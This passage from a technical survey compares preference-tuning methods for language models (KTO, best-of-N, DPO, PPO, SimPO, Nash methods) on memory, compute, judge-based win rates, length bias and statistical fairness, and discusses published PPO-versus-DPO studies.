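ORPO's supervised term directly raises the probability of the preferred answer, which neither DPO nor SimPO does. But it trains the policy to imitate that answer even when the answer is poor. If the pair were the third and fourth outputs in the example, ORPO would train the policy to imitate an output with a reward of 0.2.

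### KTO

KTO keeps the reference model and drops the pairing. It needs only single outputs with a label of desirable or undesirable, such as a thumbs up or down from a user. Its name refers to Kahneman and Tversky, whose prospect theory describes how people weigh gains and losses against a reference point. For each output, KTO computes

$$s=\beta\Big(\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)}-z_0\Big)$$

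where $z_0$ is the average KL divergence between the policy and the reference model. The loss is $\lambda_D\,[1-\sigma(s)]$ for a desirable output and $\lambda_U\,[1-\sigma(-s)]$ for an undesirable one, and the two coefficients can correct for an excess of one label. A desirable output counts as improved only if its log-probability has risen by more than the policy's average drift. With $\beta=0.1$, a rise of 2 and an average drift of 1, $s$ is 0.1 and the loss is $0.475\lambda_D$.

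KTO's gradient contains the factor $\sigma(s)(1-\sigma(s))$, which is largest at $s=0$ and shrinks in both directions. KTO therefore gives little weight to outputs that the policy has very wrong, whereas DPO gives the most weight to the pairs that the policy has most wrong. KTO's weighting protects it against mislabelled examples, but may also make it neglect the hardest correctly labelled ones.

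KTO takes less labelling effort than DPO but saves no memory, since it runs the same two models. Its single labels also leave out the comparison that a pair provides. Karouzos and colleagues made some of their KTO data by splitting preference pairs into single labelled outputs. In the example, this would label the second output undesirable when it was paired with the first, and desirable when it was paired with the third.

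### Best-of-N

Best-of-N leaves out policy training. The model generates $N$ outputs for a prompt, a reward model scores them, and the user gets the one with the highest score. In the example, $N$ is 4 and the selected output has a reward of 1.0, against an average of 0.4. The same procedure works for images.

The model's weights never change, so every output is still one that the starting model wrote. The distribution of selected outputs does shift, and by an amount one can calculate. If no two outputs tie, its KL divergence from the starting model is

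$$\log N-\frac{N-1}{N}$$

The divergence is 0.64 for $N=4$ and 3.2 for $N=64$, so sixteen times as much sampling gives five times the divergence. A large $N$ also makes it more likely that the selected output is one whose reward score is too high, so there is still a risk of exploiting the reward model even without training.

Fine-tuning uses compute once, but best-of-N requires $N$ generations and $N$ scores for every request. Training on the highest-scoring outputs is one way to avoid repeating that work. RAFT (reward-ranked fine-tuning), which Ahmadian and colleagues use as a comparison method, samples $k$ outputs per prompt and applies the ordinary SFT loss to the best one. In the example, RAFT would train on the first output and discard the other three, while RLOO would also lower the probability of the third and fourth.

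## Measuring cost and quality so that runs can be compared

RLOO drops PPO's critic but generates several answers per prompt, while SimPO generates nothing during training but needs existing preference pairs. Which method uses fewer resources depends on what one counts, so a comparison starts by listing everything each run requires: the models in memory, the tokens generated, the forward and backward passes, and work outside the run, such as training the reward model, labelling, generating pairs, and the trial runs used to find the settings. One then chooses a measure of quality and decides, before training starts, which resource both methods will get in equal amounts.

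### Memory

Training a parameter takes far more memory than keeping it frozen. *ZeRO* (2019) gives the usual figure of 16 bytes per trained parameter, assuming the Adam optimiser and a mix of 16-bit and 32-bit numbers. *Placement Semantics for Distributed Deep Learning* (2026) itemises this as 2 bytes for the parameter itself, 2 for its gradient, 4 for a more precise master copy, and 8 for the two running averages that Adam keeps. A frozen parameter needs only the first 2 bytes.

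A 7-billion-parameter model therefore takes 112 GB of memory when trained and 14 GB when frozen. PPO trains two models and keeps two frozen, so it needs $2\times112+2\times14=252$ GB if all four are this size. The last column of the table is for low-rank adapters, explained below.

| Method | Trained | Frozen | Full fine-tuning (GB) | With adapters (GB) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | Policy, critic | Reference, reward model | 252 | 29.3 |
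| RLOO or GRPO with a reward model | Policy | Reference, reward model | 140 | 28.6 |
| DPO | Policy | Reference | 126 | 14.6 |
| SimPO | Policy | None | 112 | 14.6 |

The critic accounts for 112 GB of PPO's total, eight times as much as the reference model. These figures assume that all the models are the same size, but a frozen 70-billion-parameter reward model, like the largest in *Unpacking DPO and PPO*, takes 140 GB by itself and raises GRPO's total to 266 GB.

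GPUs also come in whole units, so methods with different memory needs can require the same number of cards. With 80 GB cards, PPO needs at least four, while RLOO, DPO and SimPO each need at least two. On two cards, RLOO leaves 20 GB free, DPO 34 GB and SimPO 48 GB.

The remaining memory has to hold everything the table leaves out, including *activations*, the intermediate results that the backward pass needs. These grow with the batch size and the length of the answers. *Efficient RLHF* (Santacroce, Lu and colleagues, 2023) estimated 101.3 GB of activations for full PPO on a 7-billion-parameter Llama model with a batch of one, scaling up from smaller runs. Its figure of 111.8 GB for the models themselves is less than half the count above, so the paper evidently used a different accounting. Totals from different papers aren't comparable unless the papers state what they include.

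Generation also needs memory for a *key-value cache*, which stores results for earlier tokens so that the model doesn't recompute them at every step. If a 7-billion-parameter model has 32 layers and stores a key and a value of 4,096 numbers each per token in every layer, the cache takes about 0.5 MB per token in 16-bit precision. A batch of 64 answers of 1,000 tokens would need about 34 GB. *NgramRL* (2026) notes that this cache competes for memory with the policy, its gradients and the optimiser's data.

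### Adapters and stored probabilities

*Low-rank adapters* (LoRA) freeze the original weights and train a small correction to them. For a weight matrix $W$ with 4,096 rows and columns, the model uses $W+BA$, where $B$ has 4,096 rows and, say, 16 columns, and $A$ has the reverse shape. $A$ and $B$ have about 131,000 entries in total, compared with 16.8 million in $W$. Adapters of this size on every linear layer of a 7-billion-parameter Llama model have about 40 million parameters in total, which take 0.64 GB at 16 bytes each.

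PPO with four separate base models and adapters on the policy and critic would then take $4\times14+2\times0.64\approx57$ GB. Santacroce and colleagues measured 53.2 GB for this arrangement.

However, the four roles don't each need a separate base model. The policy and the reference model differ only in the policy's adapter, so switching the adapter off recovers the reference model. The critic and the reward model can share a base model in the same way if the critic starts as a copy of the reward model. With two base models, memory use is 29.3 GB, the figure in the table. Santacroce and colleagues trained a single base model with one output layer for text and another for rewards. Their version, Hydra-PPO, used 15.9 GB for all four roles.

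Adapters therefore nearly eliminate the differences in memory use between methods. PPO needs under 1 GB more than RLOO, down from 112 GB, and SimPO no longer saves memory compared with DPO. A paper that reports large memory savings from dropping the critic or the reference model should state whether the baseline used adapters with shared weights.

Using less memory can also save time. Hydra-PPO fit a batch of four in memory, compared with one for ordinary PPO with adapters, and took 6.47 seconds per sample instead of 18.75. Sharing one adapter between the policy and the critic reduced the time further, to 5.01 seconds, but also lowered the average win rate against the other methods from 55.5% to 46.5%. These runs don't show whether adapters reduce PPO's quality, because Santacroce and colleagues found that full fine-tuning took too much compute to run. A fair comparison of two methods therefore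 uses adapters for both or for neither.

The other way to save memory is to store the reference model's log-probabilities in advance, which reduces offline DPO's use from 126 GB to 112 GB, the same as SimPO's. This requires only one number per answer, so a dataset of 60,000 pairs needs less than a megabyte. Online methods can't do this because the answers don't exist before training starts. They can instead move the reference model to ordinary computer memory between uses, but this adds some waiting time.

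### Compute per prompt

A forward pass takes about two operations per parameter for each token, a multiplication and an addition, and a backward pass takes about twice as many. If one unit is a forward pass over a whole answer, generating an answer takes 1 unit, since the model processes each token once, and training on it takes 3. The count below ignores prompt tokens and assumes models of equal size and answers of equal length.

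For each PPO prompt, the policy generates an answer (1 unit). The reward model, reference model and critic each process it (3 units). The update then trains the policy and the critic (6 units), for a total of 10 units.

| Method | Generation | Scoring and reference | Update | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO, one pass over each batch | 1 | 3 | 6 | 10 |
| PPO, four passes over each batch | 1 | 3 | 24 | 28 |
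| RLOO or GRPO, four outputs, one pass | 4 | 8 | 12 | 24 |
| Iterative DPO, two outputs | 2 | 4 | 6 | 12 |
| Offline DPO | 0 | 2 | 6 | 8 |
| SimPO | 0 | 0 | 6 | 6 |

RLOO takes 6 units of compute per answer and PPO takes 10, so RLOO uses less compute for the same number of answers. But if RLOO samples four answers per prompt, it takes 24 units per prompt, which is more than PPO takes with one answer. Adapters reduce compute less than they reduce memory, because the backward pass still has to run through the frozen layers. It skips only the gradients of their weights, so training on an answer takes about 2 units instead of 3.

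By this count, PPO with one pass takes only a quarter more compute than offline DPO. The difference in running time is larger, because PPO's single unit of generation is much slower than the rest.

### Why generation takes so long

Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *EfficientRollout*, use a standard approximation for how long a step takes on a GPU:

$$T\approx\max\left(\frac{\text{bytes moved}}{\text{memory bandwidth}},\;\frac{\text{operations}}{\text{compute speed}}\right)$$

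To generate one token, the GPU has to read all 14 GB of weights from its memory and perform about 14 billion operations with them, or roughly one operation per byte. According to *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), an Nvidia A100 can do about 156 operations in the time it takes to read a byte. At 2 TB per second, reading the weights takes 7 milliseconds, while the arithmetic takes only 0.045 milliseconds. A 400-token answer generated alone therefore takes 2.8 seconds. Once the answer exists, a model can process all 400 tokens in about 18 milliseconds, because it has to read the weights only once.

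Generating many answers at once produces more tokens per second, because the GPUs read the model's weights once per step for all the answers. In an example from *RLHFSpec* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2025), one group of GPUs working on 24 answers produced 1,453 tokens per second, while an identical group with only one answer left produced 103.

However, batches shrink as short answers finish before long ones. In a dataset of a million real chatbot conversations, Wang and colleagues found a median answer length of 378 and a 95th percentile of 1,373. Training can't start until the longest answer in the batch is complete, so much of the hardware sits idle towards the end.

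The operation count is therefore a poor estimate of running time. For PPO with adapters, generation and scoring count as 4 units and so does the update, but Santacroce and colleagues measured 17.23 seconds per sample for generation and scoring and 1.52 for the update. Their batch of one is an extreme case, but generation also took more than 68.4% of the time in Wang and colleagues' RLHF runs, nearly 70% in Kim and colleagues' runs, and 65% to 72% in *Accelerating RL Post-Training Rollouts via System-Integrated Speculative Decoding* (2026).

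The share of time spent generating answers rises with their length. *History Rhymes* (2025) reports 84% for a coding model and 91% for a mathematics model with a limit of 16,000 tokens, and over 95% with limits of 32,000 or more. *SortedRL* (2026) reports 70% at a 16,000-token limit, so the setup matters as well. Most of these figures come from training on long chains of reasoning. The share may be smaller for preference tuning on chat answers of a few hundred tokens.

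GPU-hours also depend on the software. In *speculative decoding*, a faster model drafts several tokens and the policy checks them in parallel, which leaves the distribution of answers unchanged. In *Accelerating RL Post-Training Rollouts*, this made generation 1.77 times as fast and whole training steps 1.41 times as fast in one setting, with indistinguishable accuracy. With the same algorithm and number of samples, GPU-hours fell by almost a third. A comparison that runs PPO with a slow generation engine will make DPO look better than it is, so a report of GPU-hours should name the hardware and the engine.

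### Costs outside the run

Training a reward model on a preference pair takes 6 units, 3 for each answer. Suppose PPO uses 60,000 prompts and a reward model trained on 60,000 pairs, while DPO trains once on the same pairs. Including reward model training raises PPO's total from 10 to 16 units per prompt, twice DPO's 8. If PPO can use an existing reward model, or if ten later runs share the new one, most of this extra compute disappears. Labelling costs the same for both methods here because they use the same pairs.

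Producing the preference pairs can take more compute than training on them. In Meng and colleagues' recipe for SimPO, writing and ranking five answers per prompt takes 10 units if the ranking model is as large as the policy, while training takes 6. Someone who downloads the finished pairs avoids this compute, but a comparison with an online method should still list it, because the online method generates its answers during the run.

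The compute used for tuning is easy to leave out of a comparison. Trying four learning rates takes four times the compute of a single run. A method that works at its default settings can therefore use less compute overall than one that needs less per run but has a hyperparameter that needs careful tuning.

### Win rates from a language-model judge

Most comparisons of chat quality use a win rate, with a strong language model as the judge. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (2023) found that strong judges agreed with human preferences over 80% of the time, about as often as human experts agreed with each other. The paper also introduced MT-Bench, a set of 80 two-turn questions on which the judge scores each answer out of 10.

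AlpacaEval 2 compares a model's answers to 805 instructions with those of a baseline, GPT-4 Turbo. For each instruction, a judge also based on GPT-4 Turbo gives the probability that it prefers the tested model's answer. The win rate is the average of these probabilities.

Arena-Hard is meant to test models on harder questions. Li, Chiang and colleagues (2024), in *From Crowdsourced Data to High-Quality Benchmarks*, started from 200,000 prompts that people had typed into Chatbot Arena, a site where users compare anonymous models. They grouped the prompts by topic, had GPT-4 Turbo rate them for qualities such as specificity and complexity, and kept 500. The judge writes its own answer first, then compares the tested model's answer with one from an older version of GPT-4. It makes the comparison twice, with the order swapped, because judges can favour an answer for its position.

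Li and colleagues also measured how well each benchmark separates models, using the share of model pairs whose 95% confidence intervals don't overlap. Among 20 leading models, Arena-Hard separated 87.4% of pairs, length-controlled AlpacaEval 2 separated 83.2%, and MT-Bench separated only 22.6%. Li and colleagues designed Arena-Hard, so the comparison may favor it, but its lead over MT-Bench is large. A difference of a tenth of a point on MT-Bench is weak evidence that one method is better.

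A benchmark that correlates highly with human rankings and ranks GPT-4 above a 7-billion-parameter model may still be unable to rank two fine-tuned versions of one 8-billion-parameter model. Length-controlled AlpacaEval 2 has a rank correlation with Chatbot Arena of 0.98 across 38 models, according to its designers, but 0.92 across the 20 models that Li and colleagues compared. Both sets include models of very different ability, whereas two fine-tuned versions of one model are much closer together.

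Judges also make mistakes that a correlation can hide. *JudgeBench* (2024) uses pairs in which one answer is objectively correct and the other is wrong. Using the Arena-Hard prompt, GPT-4o picked the correct answer 56.6% of the time overall, against 50% for guessing. The pairs were deliberately difficult and the judge is an older model, but the result suggests that win rates measure style and apparent helpfulness better than correctness. For mathematics or code, checking the answers directly is more reliable.

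A win rate should be reported with the rule used to count ties. On one dataset in Santacroce and colleagues' study, Hydra-PPO won 47% of comparisons with the SFT model, lost 39% and tied the rest. Its win rate is 47% if ties count as non-wins, 54% if they count as half a win, and 55% if they are left out.

### Length bias

Judges tend to prefer longer answers, and preference training tends to make answers longer, so a method can raise its win rate without improving the content. Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues (2024) measured this effect in *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* by asking GPT-4 Turbo to be either concise or detailed and comparing those answers with its ordinary ones. Its win rate was 22.9% with the concise instruction and 64.3% with the detailed one.

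Their correction fits a logistic regression to the judge's preferences:

$$P(\text{win})=\sigma\Big((\theta_m-\theta_b)+\phi\,\tanh\!\Big(\frac{\ell_m-\ell_b}{s}\Big)+(\psi_m-\psi_b)\,\gamma_x\Big)$$

The first term is the general difference in quality between the tested model $m$ and the baseline $b$. The second depends on the difference in answer length, $\ell_m-\ell_b$, divided by its standard deviation $s$, and the $\tanh$ limits the effect of very large differences. The third accounts for the difficulty $\gamma_x$ of each instruction. Setting the length term to zero after fitting and averaging the predicted probabilities estimates the win rate the model would have had if its answers were as long as the baseline's. If, for one instruction, the length term is 0.6 and the other two add up to $-0.4$, the fitted win probability is $\sigma(0.2)\approx0.55$ and the length-controlled one is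 $\sigma(-0.4)\approx0.40$.

The correction narrowed GPT-4 Turbo's range to 41.9% to 51.6%. The largest falls in rank were among open models trained with RLHF. This comparison covers models of that kind, which is a good reason to distrust uncorrected win rates for PPO or DPO.

The length correction is incomplete. *Following Length Constraints in Instructions* (2024) raised one model's length-controlled win rate from 23% to 29% just by changing the requested length. The regression also treats any benefit of length as bias, although some questions need a longer answer. It is therefore best to report the ordinary win rate, the length-controlled win rate and the average length together.

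### Reward against KL divergence

For methods that train with a reward model, the average reward can be a misleading measure of quality. In *over-optimisation*, the training reward keeps rising while the quality that people would see stops improving or falls.

Santacroce and colleagues trained reward models on StackExchange questions and answers. The answers with the most votes were longer on average, so the reward models mostly learned to reward length. During PPO, policies often learned to repeat themselves. PPO with adapters had an aggregate win rate of 49.4%, below the SFT model's 51.7%. On a summarisation dataset, its win rate was 55.5%, compared with 46.0% for the SFT model.

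A plot of reward against KL divergence makes this easier to see. For several checkpoints of each run, one samples answers from the policy, scores them, and averages $\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)-\log\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)$ to estimate the divergence from the reference model. The scorer should be a reward model or judge that was not used in training. If its score falls as the divergence grows, training has gone on too long.

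Such a plot also prevents unfair comparisons between settings. Suppose method A ends with a reward of 1.2 at a divergence of 20, and method B with 1.0 at a divergence of 8. A may be better, or it may have had a weaker KL penalty. If A's earlier checkpoint at a divergence of 8 scored 0.8, B achieved more reward at the same divergence. Best-of-N gives a useful third curve because its divergence can be calculated from $N$ without a training run. The log-ratio is a sum over tokens, so a policy that writes longer answers tends to show a larger divergence even if it has changed no more per token.

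### Sampling error

A win rate is an estimate from a limited number of prompts. If each of $n$ prompts gives an independent win or loss and the true win rate is $p$, the standard error is

$$\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

For a win rate of 78% on 600 prompts, the standard error is $\sqrt{0.78\times0.22/600}\approx0.017$, or 1.7 percentage points. The 95% confidence interval is about two standard errors each way, or roughly 74.7% to 81.3%. If another method scores 75% on a separate set of 600 prompts, the standard error of the difference is about 2.4 points, so the 3-point gap could easily be due to chance.

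For a win rate near 50%, the standard error is about 1.8 percentage points with AlpacaEval's 805 prompts and 2.2 with Arena-Hard's 500. The formula overstates the error somewhat when the judge gives probabilities, as AlpacaEval's does, because probabilities vary less than outright wins and losses. Quadrupling the number of prompts halves the error. For two methods with win rates near 50%, reducing the standard error of the difference to half a point would take about 20,000 prompts each.

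Testing both methods on the same prompts is a cheaper way to reduce noise. Hard prompts then lower both scores, so part of the noise cancels when one score is subtracted from the other. Evaluators can compute this difference for each prompt, then resample the prompts many times (*bootstrapping*) to see how much the average difference varies.

This error covers only the choice of prompts. Training the same method again with another random seed gives a different policy, and testing a single policy on more prompts does not measure how much the policies differ.

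### Same data, equal tuning and several seeds

A fair comparison of two methods starts both from the same SFT model and uses the same prompts and source of preferences. An online method that gets its labels from a strong new reward model has an advantage over DPO trained on old human preference pairs, regardless of which loss is better.

Tuning every method equally is harder. Gao and colleagues point out that PPO's results vary widely with implementation details that look unimportant. If a paper tunes its own method carefully but runs PPO or DPO at default settings, part of the difference it reports comes from the tuning. The simplest rule is to give each method the same number of trial runs and choose among those runs using prompts that aren't in the final test.

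Nan, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Exploration for Iterative Nash Preference Optimization*, provide unusually detailed records for checking these points. Nash preference optimisation drops the assumption that every answer has a hidden score, so it can handle circular preferences. It looks for a policy that no other policy beats more than half the time, with a KL penalty on both. The study compares three online methods on Llama-3-8B-Instruct:

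- XPO, a form of online DPO with an added term that encourages exploration.
- INPO, an existing iterative method for the Nash objective.
- DENPO, the study's own method, which also trains a second policy to supply informative opponents.

INPO, DENPO and XPO all used 20,000 prompts per iteration for three iterations, the same learning rate, and preferences from the same reward model. Nan and colleagues tried four step sizes for INPO and DENPO and trained each setting with three seeds, but they show only one setting for XPO. The comparison between INPO and DENPO is therefore fairer than the comparison of either with XPO.

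Changing only the step size can reverse the ranking of INPO and DENPO. At the shared default, INPO had the higher mean on all four benchmark scores, including 53.7% to DENPO's 52.0% on length-controlled AlpacaEval 2 with GPT-4o mini as the judge. The largest step size raised DENPO's score to 58.3% and lowered INPO's to 30.2%. With each method at its best setting, DENPO leads by 4.6 points.

Across the three seeds, the standard deviations at those best settings were 1.0 for DENPO and 0.4 for INPO, so the lead is unlikely to be due to the choice of seed. With GPT-4 Turbo as the judge, the lead shrinks to 2.1 points, and the seeds vary enough to leave some doubt about it. DENPO's win rate also drops from 58.3% to 47.9% under that judge, which shows why win rates from different judges shouldn't be compared directly.

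### Choosing the budget

Nan and colleagues say in their introduction that DENPO does better at matched computational cost. Their main results match the number of prompts and iterations, and an appendix gives the costs separately:

| Cost | XPO | INPO | DENPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers generated per prompt | 16 | 8 | 8 |
| Judge evaluations per prompt | 16 | 20 | 16 |
| Tokens per iteration (millions) | 100 | 54 | 68 |
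| Optimiser steps per iteration | 217 | 109 | 311 |
| GPU-hours per iteration | 12.5 | 7.2 | 15.9 |

INPO uses the fewest GPU-hours but the most judge evaluations. DENPO processes about a third fewer tokens than XPO but takes 27% more GPU-hours, which is consistent with its training two policies per iteration. Answers in this study had at most 512 tokens, so generation took a smaller share of the running time than it does in long reasoning tasks, and token counts would have been a misleading measure of time.

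DENPO therefore uses 2.2 times as many GPU-hours as INPO for the same number of iterations. To correct for this, Nan and colleagues ran one seed of INPO's strongest variant for three more iterations. The table compares the budgets using AlpacaEval 2, with GPT-4o mini as the judge.

| What the comparison holds equal | INPO | DENPO |
|---|---|---|
| Three iterations, default step size | 53.7% | 52.0% |
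| Three iterations, best step size for each | 53.7% | 58.3% |
| 46 to 48 GPU-hours, last checkpoint, one seed | 45.6% | 57.9% |
| The same, with INPO's best earlier checkpoint | 54.0% | 57.9% |

DENPO still leads at this larger budget, but the size of its lead depends heavily on which INPO checkpoint is used, because INPO got worse with further training. The lead is 12.3 points over INPO's last checkpoint and 3.8 over its best. Against the best checkpoint, DENPO scores 54.0% to 51.8% on Arena-Hard, a gap of about one standard error for 500 prompts, and ties on MT-Bench.

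A smaller budget might reverse the ranking. After one iteration, DENPO was behind INPO on AlpacaEval 2 with both judges. At about 21 GPU-hours, INPO would have finished three iterations and DENPO only one, so INPO would probably have led on that benchmark. Nan and colleagues don't report this comparison, but it can be worked out from their records.

Which budget to compare depends on which resource is scarce. If people supply the preferences, their comparisons may cost more than the computing, so the number of comparisons is the better measure. INPO used 600,000 pairwise queries in three iterations, while DENPO reached higher mean scores with 320,000 in two. If GPUs are the constraint, GPU-hours on the same hardware are the better measure. For someone who still has to find the settings, the total should also include the search. The run that Nan and colleagues tracked took 48 GPU-hours, so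 DENPO's four step sizes with three seeds each would take roughly 570 if every run used as many.

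## PPO against DPO on language tasks

PPO outperforms DPO in most published comparisons on text, but the results range from a gap of a fraction of a point to DPO failing completely. The two best-known studies date from 2024 and used models of the Llama 2 generation. Their scores are now out of date, but their designs still show what can affect the outcome of such a comparison.

### Dialogue and safety

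OpenAI and Anthropic had used PPO for ChatGPT and Claude, but DPO scored higher on academic benchmarks. Xu and colleagues suspected that academic researchers were running PPO with poor settings.

Their dialogue test used Llama-2-7B and HH-RLHF, a set of 170,000 comparisons of assistant replies. They scored the results with a reward model not used in training and with GPT-4 as a judge.

| Method | Reward | Wins / ties / losses against SFT (%) |
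|---|---|---|
| SFT | 0.532 | |
| DPO | 0.611 | 53 / 31 / 16 |
| Iterative DPO | 0.678 | 54 / 33 / 13 |
| PPO | 0.718 | 58 / 29 / 13 |

Iterative DPO closed about 63% of the reward gap between offline DPO and PPO. Like PPO, it uses a reward model and learns from answers generated during training, so these two features probably explain most of PPO's lead over offline DPO here. GPT-4 preferred PPO to offline DPO by 42% to 30% and to iterative DPO by 36% to 28%; the rest were ties.

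The safety test used SafeRLHF, whose answer pairs have separate labels for helpfulness and safety. Xu and colleagues merged these labels into one preference, choosing the more helpful answer if both were safe and the safer one otherwise. They began with Llama-2-7B fine-tuned on Alpaca, a general instruction dataset, then changed DPO's starting model and data step by step. Helpfulness in the table is relative to a publicly released model.

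| Training | Safe answers | Helpfulness |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 41.6% | $-2.62$ |
| DPO | 55.4% | $-4.19$ |
| DPO after extra SFT on safe answers | 71.8% | $-1.62$ |
| The same, minus pairs with two unsafe answers | 80.8% | 2.46 |
| The same, also minus pairs with two safe answers | 95.8% | $-2.86$ |
| Iterative DPO, fourth round | 99.9% | $-2.96$ |
| PPO | 99.5% | 1.69 |
| PPO after extra SFT on safe answers | 99.6% | 4.47 |

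Starting DPO from a better model and training it on cleaner pairs cut its safety gap with PPO from 44 points to 4, with no change to the loss. The last filtering step reduced helpfulness because it removed pairs with two safe answers, and the helpfulness label counts only in those pairs. Only PPO did well on both safety and helpfulness in these runs. Iterative DPO matched PPO on safety but stayed far behind on helpfulness, so training on newly generated answers doesn't explain PPO's result by itself.

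### Code, and the settings PPO needs

The gaps between PPO and DPO are widest on APPS and CodeContests, two collections of programming contest problems with test cases. PPO's reward on APPS was 10 if a program passed every test and 0 otherwise. For iterative DPO on APPS, Xu and colleagues sampled five programs per problem and labeled them with the same tests. If all five failed, they used a correct solution from the dataset as the preferred answer.

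The APPS figures below are the share of problems that at least one of five generated programs solved. For CodeContests, each model generated 1,000 programs per problem, and up to ten could be submitted after a check against the public tests.

| Test and model size | SFT | Iterative DPO | PPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| APPS introductory, 7B | 30.0% | 20.9% | 29.4% |
| APPS introductory, 13B | 33.7% | 33.0% | 36.4% |
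| APPS introductory, 34B | 38.6% | 34.2% | 44.4% |
| APPS competition, 34B | 3.9% | 3.7% | 9.1% |
| CodeContests, 34B | 15.2% | 3.2% | 22.4% |

PPO improved the larger models but not the smallest one. On CodeContests, it raised the score from 15.2% to 22.4%. The paper's introduction highlights a rise from 16.4% to 22.4%, but the 16.4% is AlphaCode's score, not DPO's. AlphaCode is a separate 41-billion-parameter system that also wrote programs in C++.

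Offline DPO fell from 15% to 0.0% on CodeContests and produced meaningless snippets of code. This collapse shows that one DPO set-up failed, but it is weak evidence of the usual difference between the methods. The code tests also don't compare ways of learning from preferences, because PPO received a nearly perfect verifiable reward, while DPO used pairs built from that reward, some of which contained programs that the policy would never have written.

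Xu and colleagues credit three settings for PPO's results. *Advantage normalisation* subtracts the batch's mean advantage from each advantage and divides by the standard deviation, so the size of an update doesn't depend on the scale of the rewards. *Large batches* average out more of the noise. A *moving-average reference model* gradually shifts the reference weights towards the policy's during training. The KL penalty then limits how fast the policy drifts rather than tying it to the SFT model, which matters on tasks where the policy has to change a lot.

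They added the settings one after another:

| PPO version | HH-RLHF reward | APPS introductory | APPS interview | APPS competition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT, for comparison | 0.532 | 38.6% | 10.1% | 3.9% |
| Baseline, batch of 64 | 0.706 | 18.0% | 2.4% | 1.1% |
| With advantage normalisation | 0.716 | 38.1% | 11.4% | 4.6% |
| And a large batch | 0.716 | 42.3% | 14.6% | 7.5% |
| And a moving-average reference | 0.718 | 44.4% | 18.0% | 9.1% |

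On dialogue, the settings make little difference, and even baseline PPO beats both versions of DPO. On code, someone who tested only the baseline would have concluded that PPO makes the model much worse. Xu and colleagues say that large batches helped most, but in this table advantage normalisation accounts for 20 of the 26 points gained on introductory problems. They added the settings in a fixed order, so the table can't fully separate the effect of each.

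### An output that no pair mentions

Xu and colleagues also argue that DPO is flawed in principle. According to their theorem, every policy that PPO can reach from a set of preference pairs also minimises the DPO loss, but PPO cannot reach some of the policies that do so. They prove the second part with an example that has one prompt, three possible outputs and a single preference pair, in which output 1 beats output 2.

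| | Output 1 | Output 2 | Output 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| One policy that minimises the DPO loss | 0.1 | 0 | 0.9 |
| PPO's policy | 1 | 0 | 0 |

If $a$ and $b$ are the policy's probabilities for outputs 1 and 2, the DPO loss is

$$\log\Big(1+\Big(\frac{b}{a}\Big)^{\beta}\Big)$$

The loss reaches its minimum of zero whenever $b=0$, whatever the value of $a$. A policy can therefore put 90% of its probability on output 3, which nobody has rated, and still minimize the loss. PPO can't do this, because its optimal policy gives zero probability to any output that has zero probability under the reference model.

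The example depends on the reference model giving output 3 zero probability. A language model gives every output at least a tiny probability, so suppose the reference probabilities are 0.45, 0.45 and 0.10. Every policy is then optimal for some reward function, by Rafailov and colleagues' result about implicit rewards. The reward function for the bad policy ranks output 1 far above output 2, so it fits the one labelled pair perfectly. If the reward model learns that function, PPO also puts 90% on output 3. With no zeros in the reference model, PPO and DPO have the same possible solutions and differ only in which one training finds. *Preference learning made easy* (2025) contains a similar three-output example, which also gives the bad output zero probability under the reference model.

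The example also assumes that training minimises the loss exactly and could reach any minimum. Real training starts at the reference model and stops early. Suppose the policy stores a separate logit (an unnormalised log-probability) for each output. The ratio $b/a$ depends only on the logits of outputs 1 and 2, so DPO's gradient does not change output 3's logit. Raising output 1's logit by 2 and lowering output 2's by 2 changes the probabilities from 0.45, 0.45 and 0.10 to 0.95, 0.02 and 0.03, so output 3 becomes less likely. An output whose probability starts at exactly zero stays at zero under DPO, and *Gradient Imbalance in Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) uses a theorem to this effect to dispute Xu and colleagues' example.

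Neural networks share weights across answers instead of having a separate logit for each, so lowering one answer's probability can raise others. Xu and colleagues trained small networks on eight prompts with eight possible outputs, and DPO raised the probability of one unseen output from 0.11 to 0.23, while PPO kept the probabilities of unseen outputs low. *Gradient Imbalance in Direct Preference Optimization* points out that the reward model in that test also overrated unseen outputs, so PPO's protection came from the KL penalty during policy training.

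Measurements on language models are consistent with this. *Rethinking DPO* (2025) tracked the combined probability of the preferred and rejected answers and found that it declined steadily during DPO training. The lost probability has to go to other outputs, and *Stable Preference Optimization* (2025) found that some of it goes to outputs that were already likely after SFT. The practical risk in DPO is therefore less extreme than in the three-output example. The loss doesn't control the probability of answers outside the pairs, and some that were already likely after SFT may become more likely. How much harm this does is unclear, because any particular long answer has a negligible probability to begin with. The decline matters if similar answers also lose probability, which *Rethinking DPO* considers likely.

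### The same data for both methods

*Unpacking DPO and PPO* avoids the main problem with the code tests, in which the two methods learned from different information. For each of five datasets, it trained one model with DPO on the preference pairs and another with PPO, using prompts from the same dataset and a reward model trained on the same pairs. The starting model was Tülu 2, a 13-billion-parameter fine-tune of Llama 2. Each dataset had at most 60,908 examples, and Chatbot Arena had 20,465. Eleven benchmarks covered six skill categories, which are weighted equally in the averages below. The last four columns give PPO's score minus DPO's.

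| Dataset | DPO average | PPO average | Reasoning | Coding | Truthfulness | Safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| StackExchange | 56.7 | 57.3 | 0.0 | +4.0 | $-2.0$ | +0.6 |
| Chatbot Arena | 54.7 | 55.9 | $-1.0$ | +0.5 | $-2.7$ | +12.1 |
| HH-RLHF | 57.8 | 57.9 | +1.0 | +1.7 | $-2.0$ | $-0.6$ |
| Nectar | 58.4 | 58.7 | +5.4 | +6.6 | $-8.0$ | $-0.7$ |
| UltraFeedback | 61.0 | 62.2 | +1.1 | +1.8 | +2.2 | $-0.1$ |
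| Mean | 57.7 | 58.4 | +1.3 | +2.9 | $-2.5$ | +2.3 |

PPO has a higher average than DPO on all five datasets, and its overall lead of 0.7 points is statistically significant. The mean difference is about zero in the factuality and instruction-following categories.

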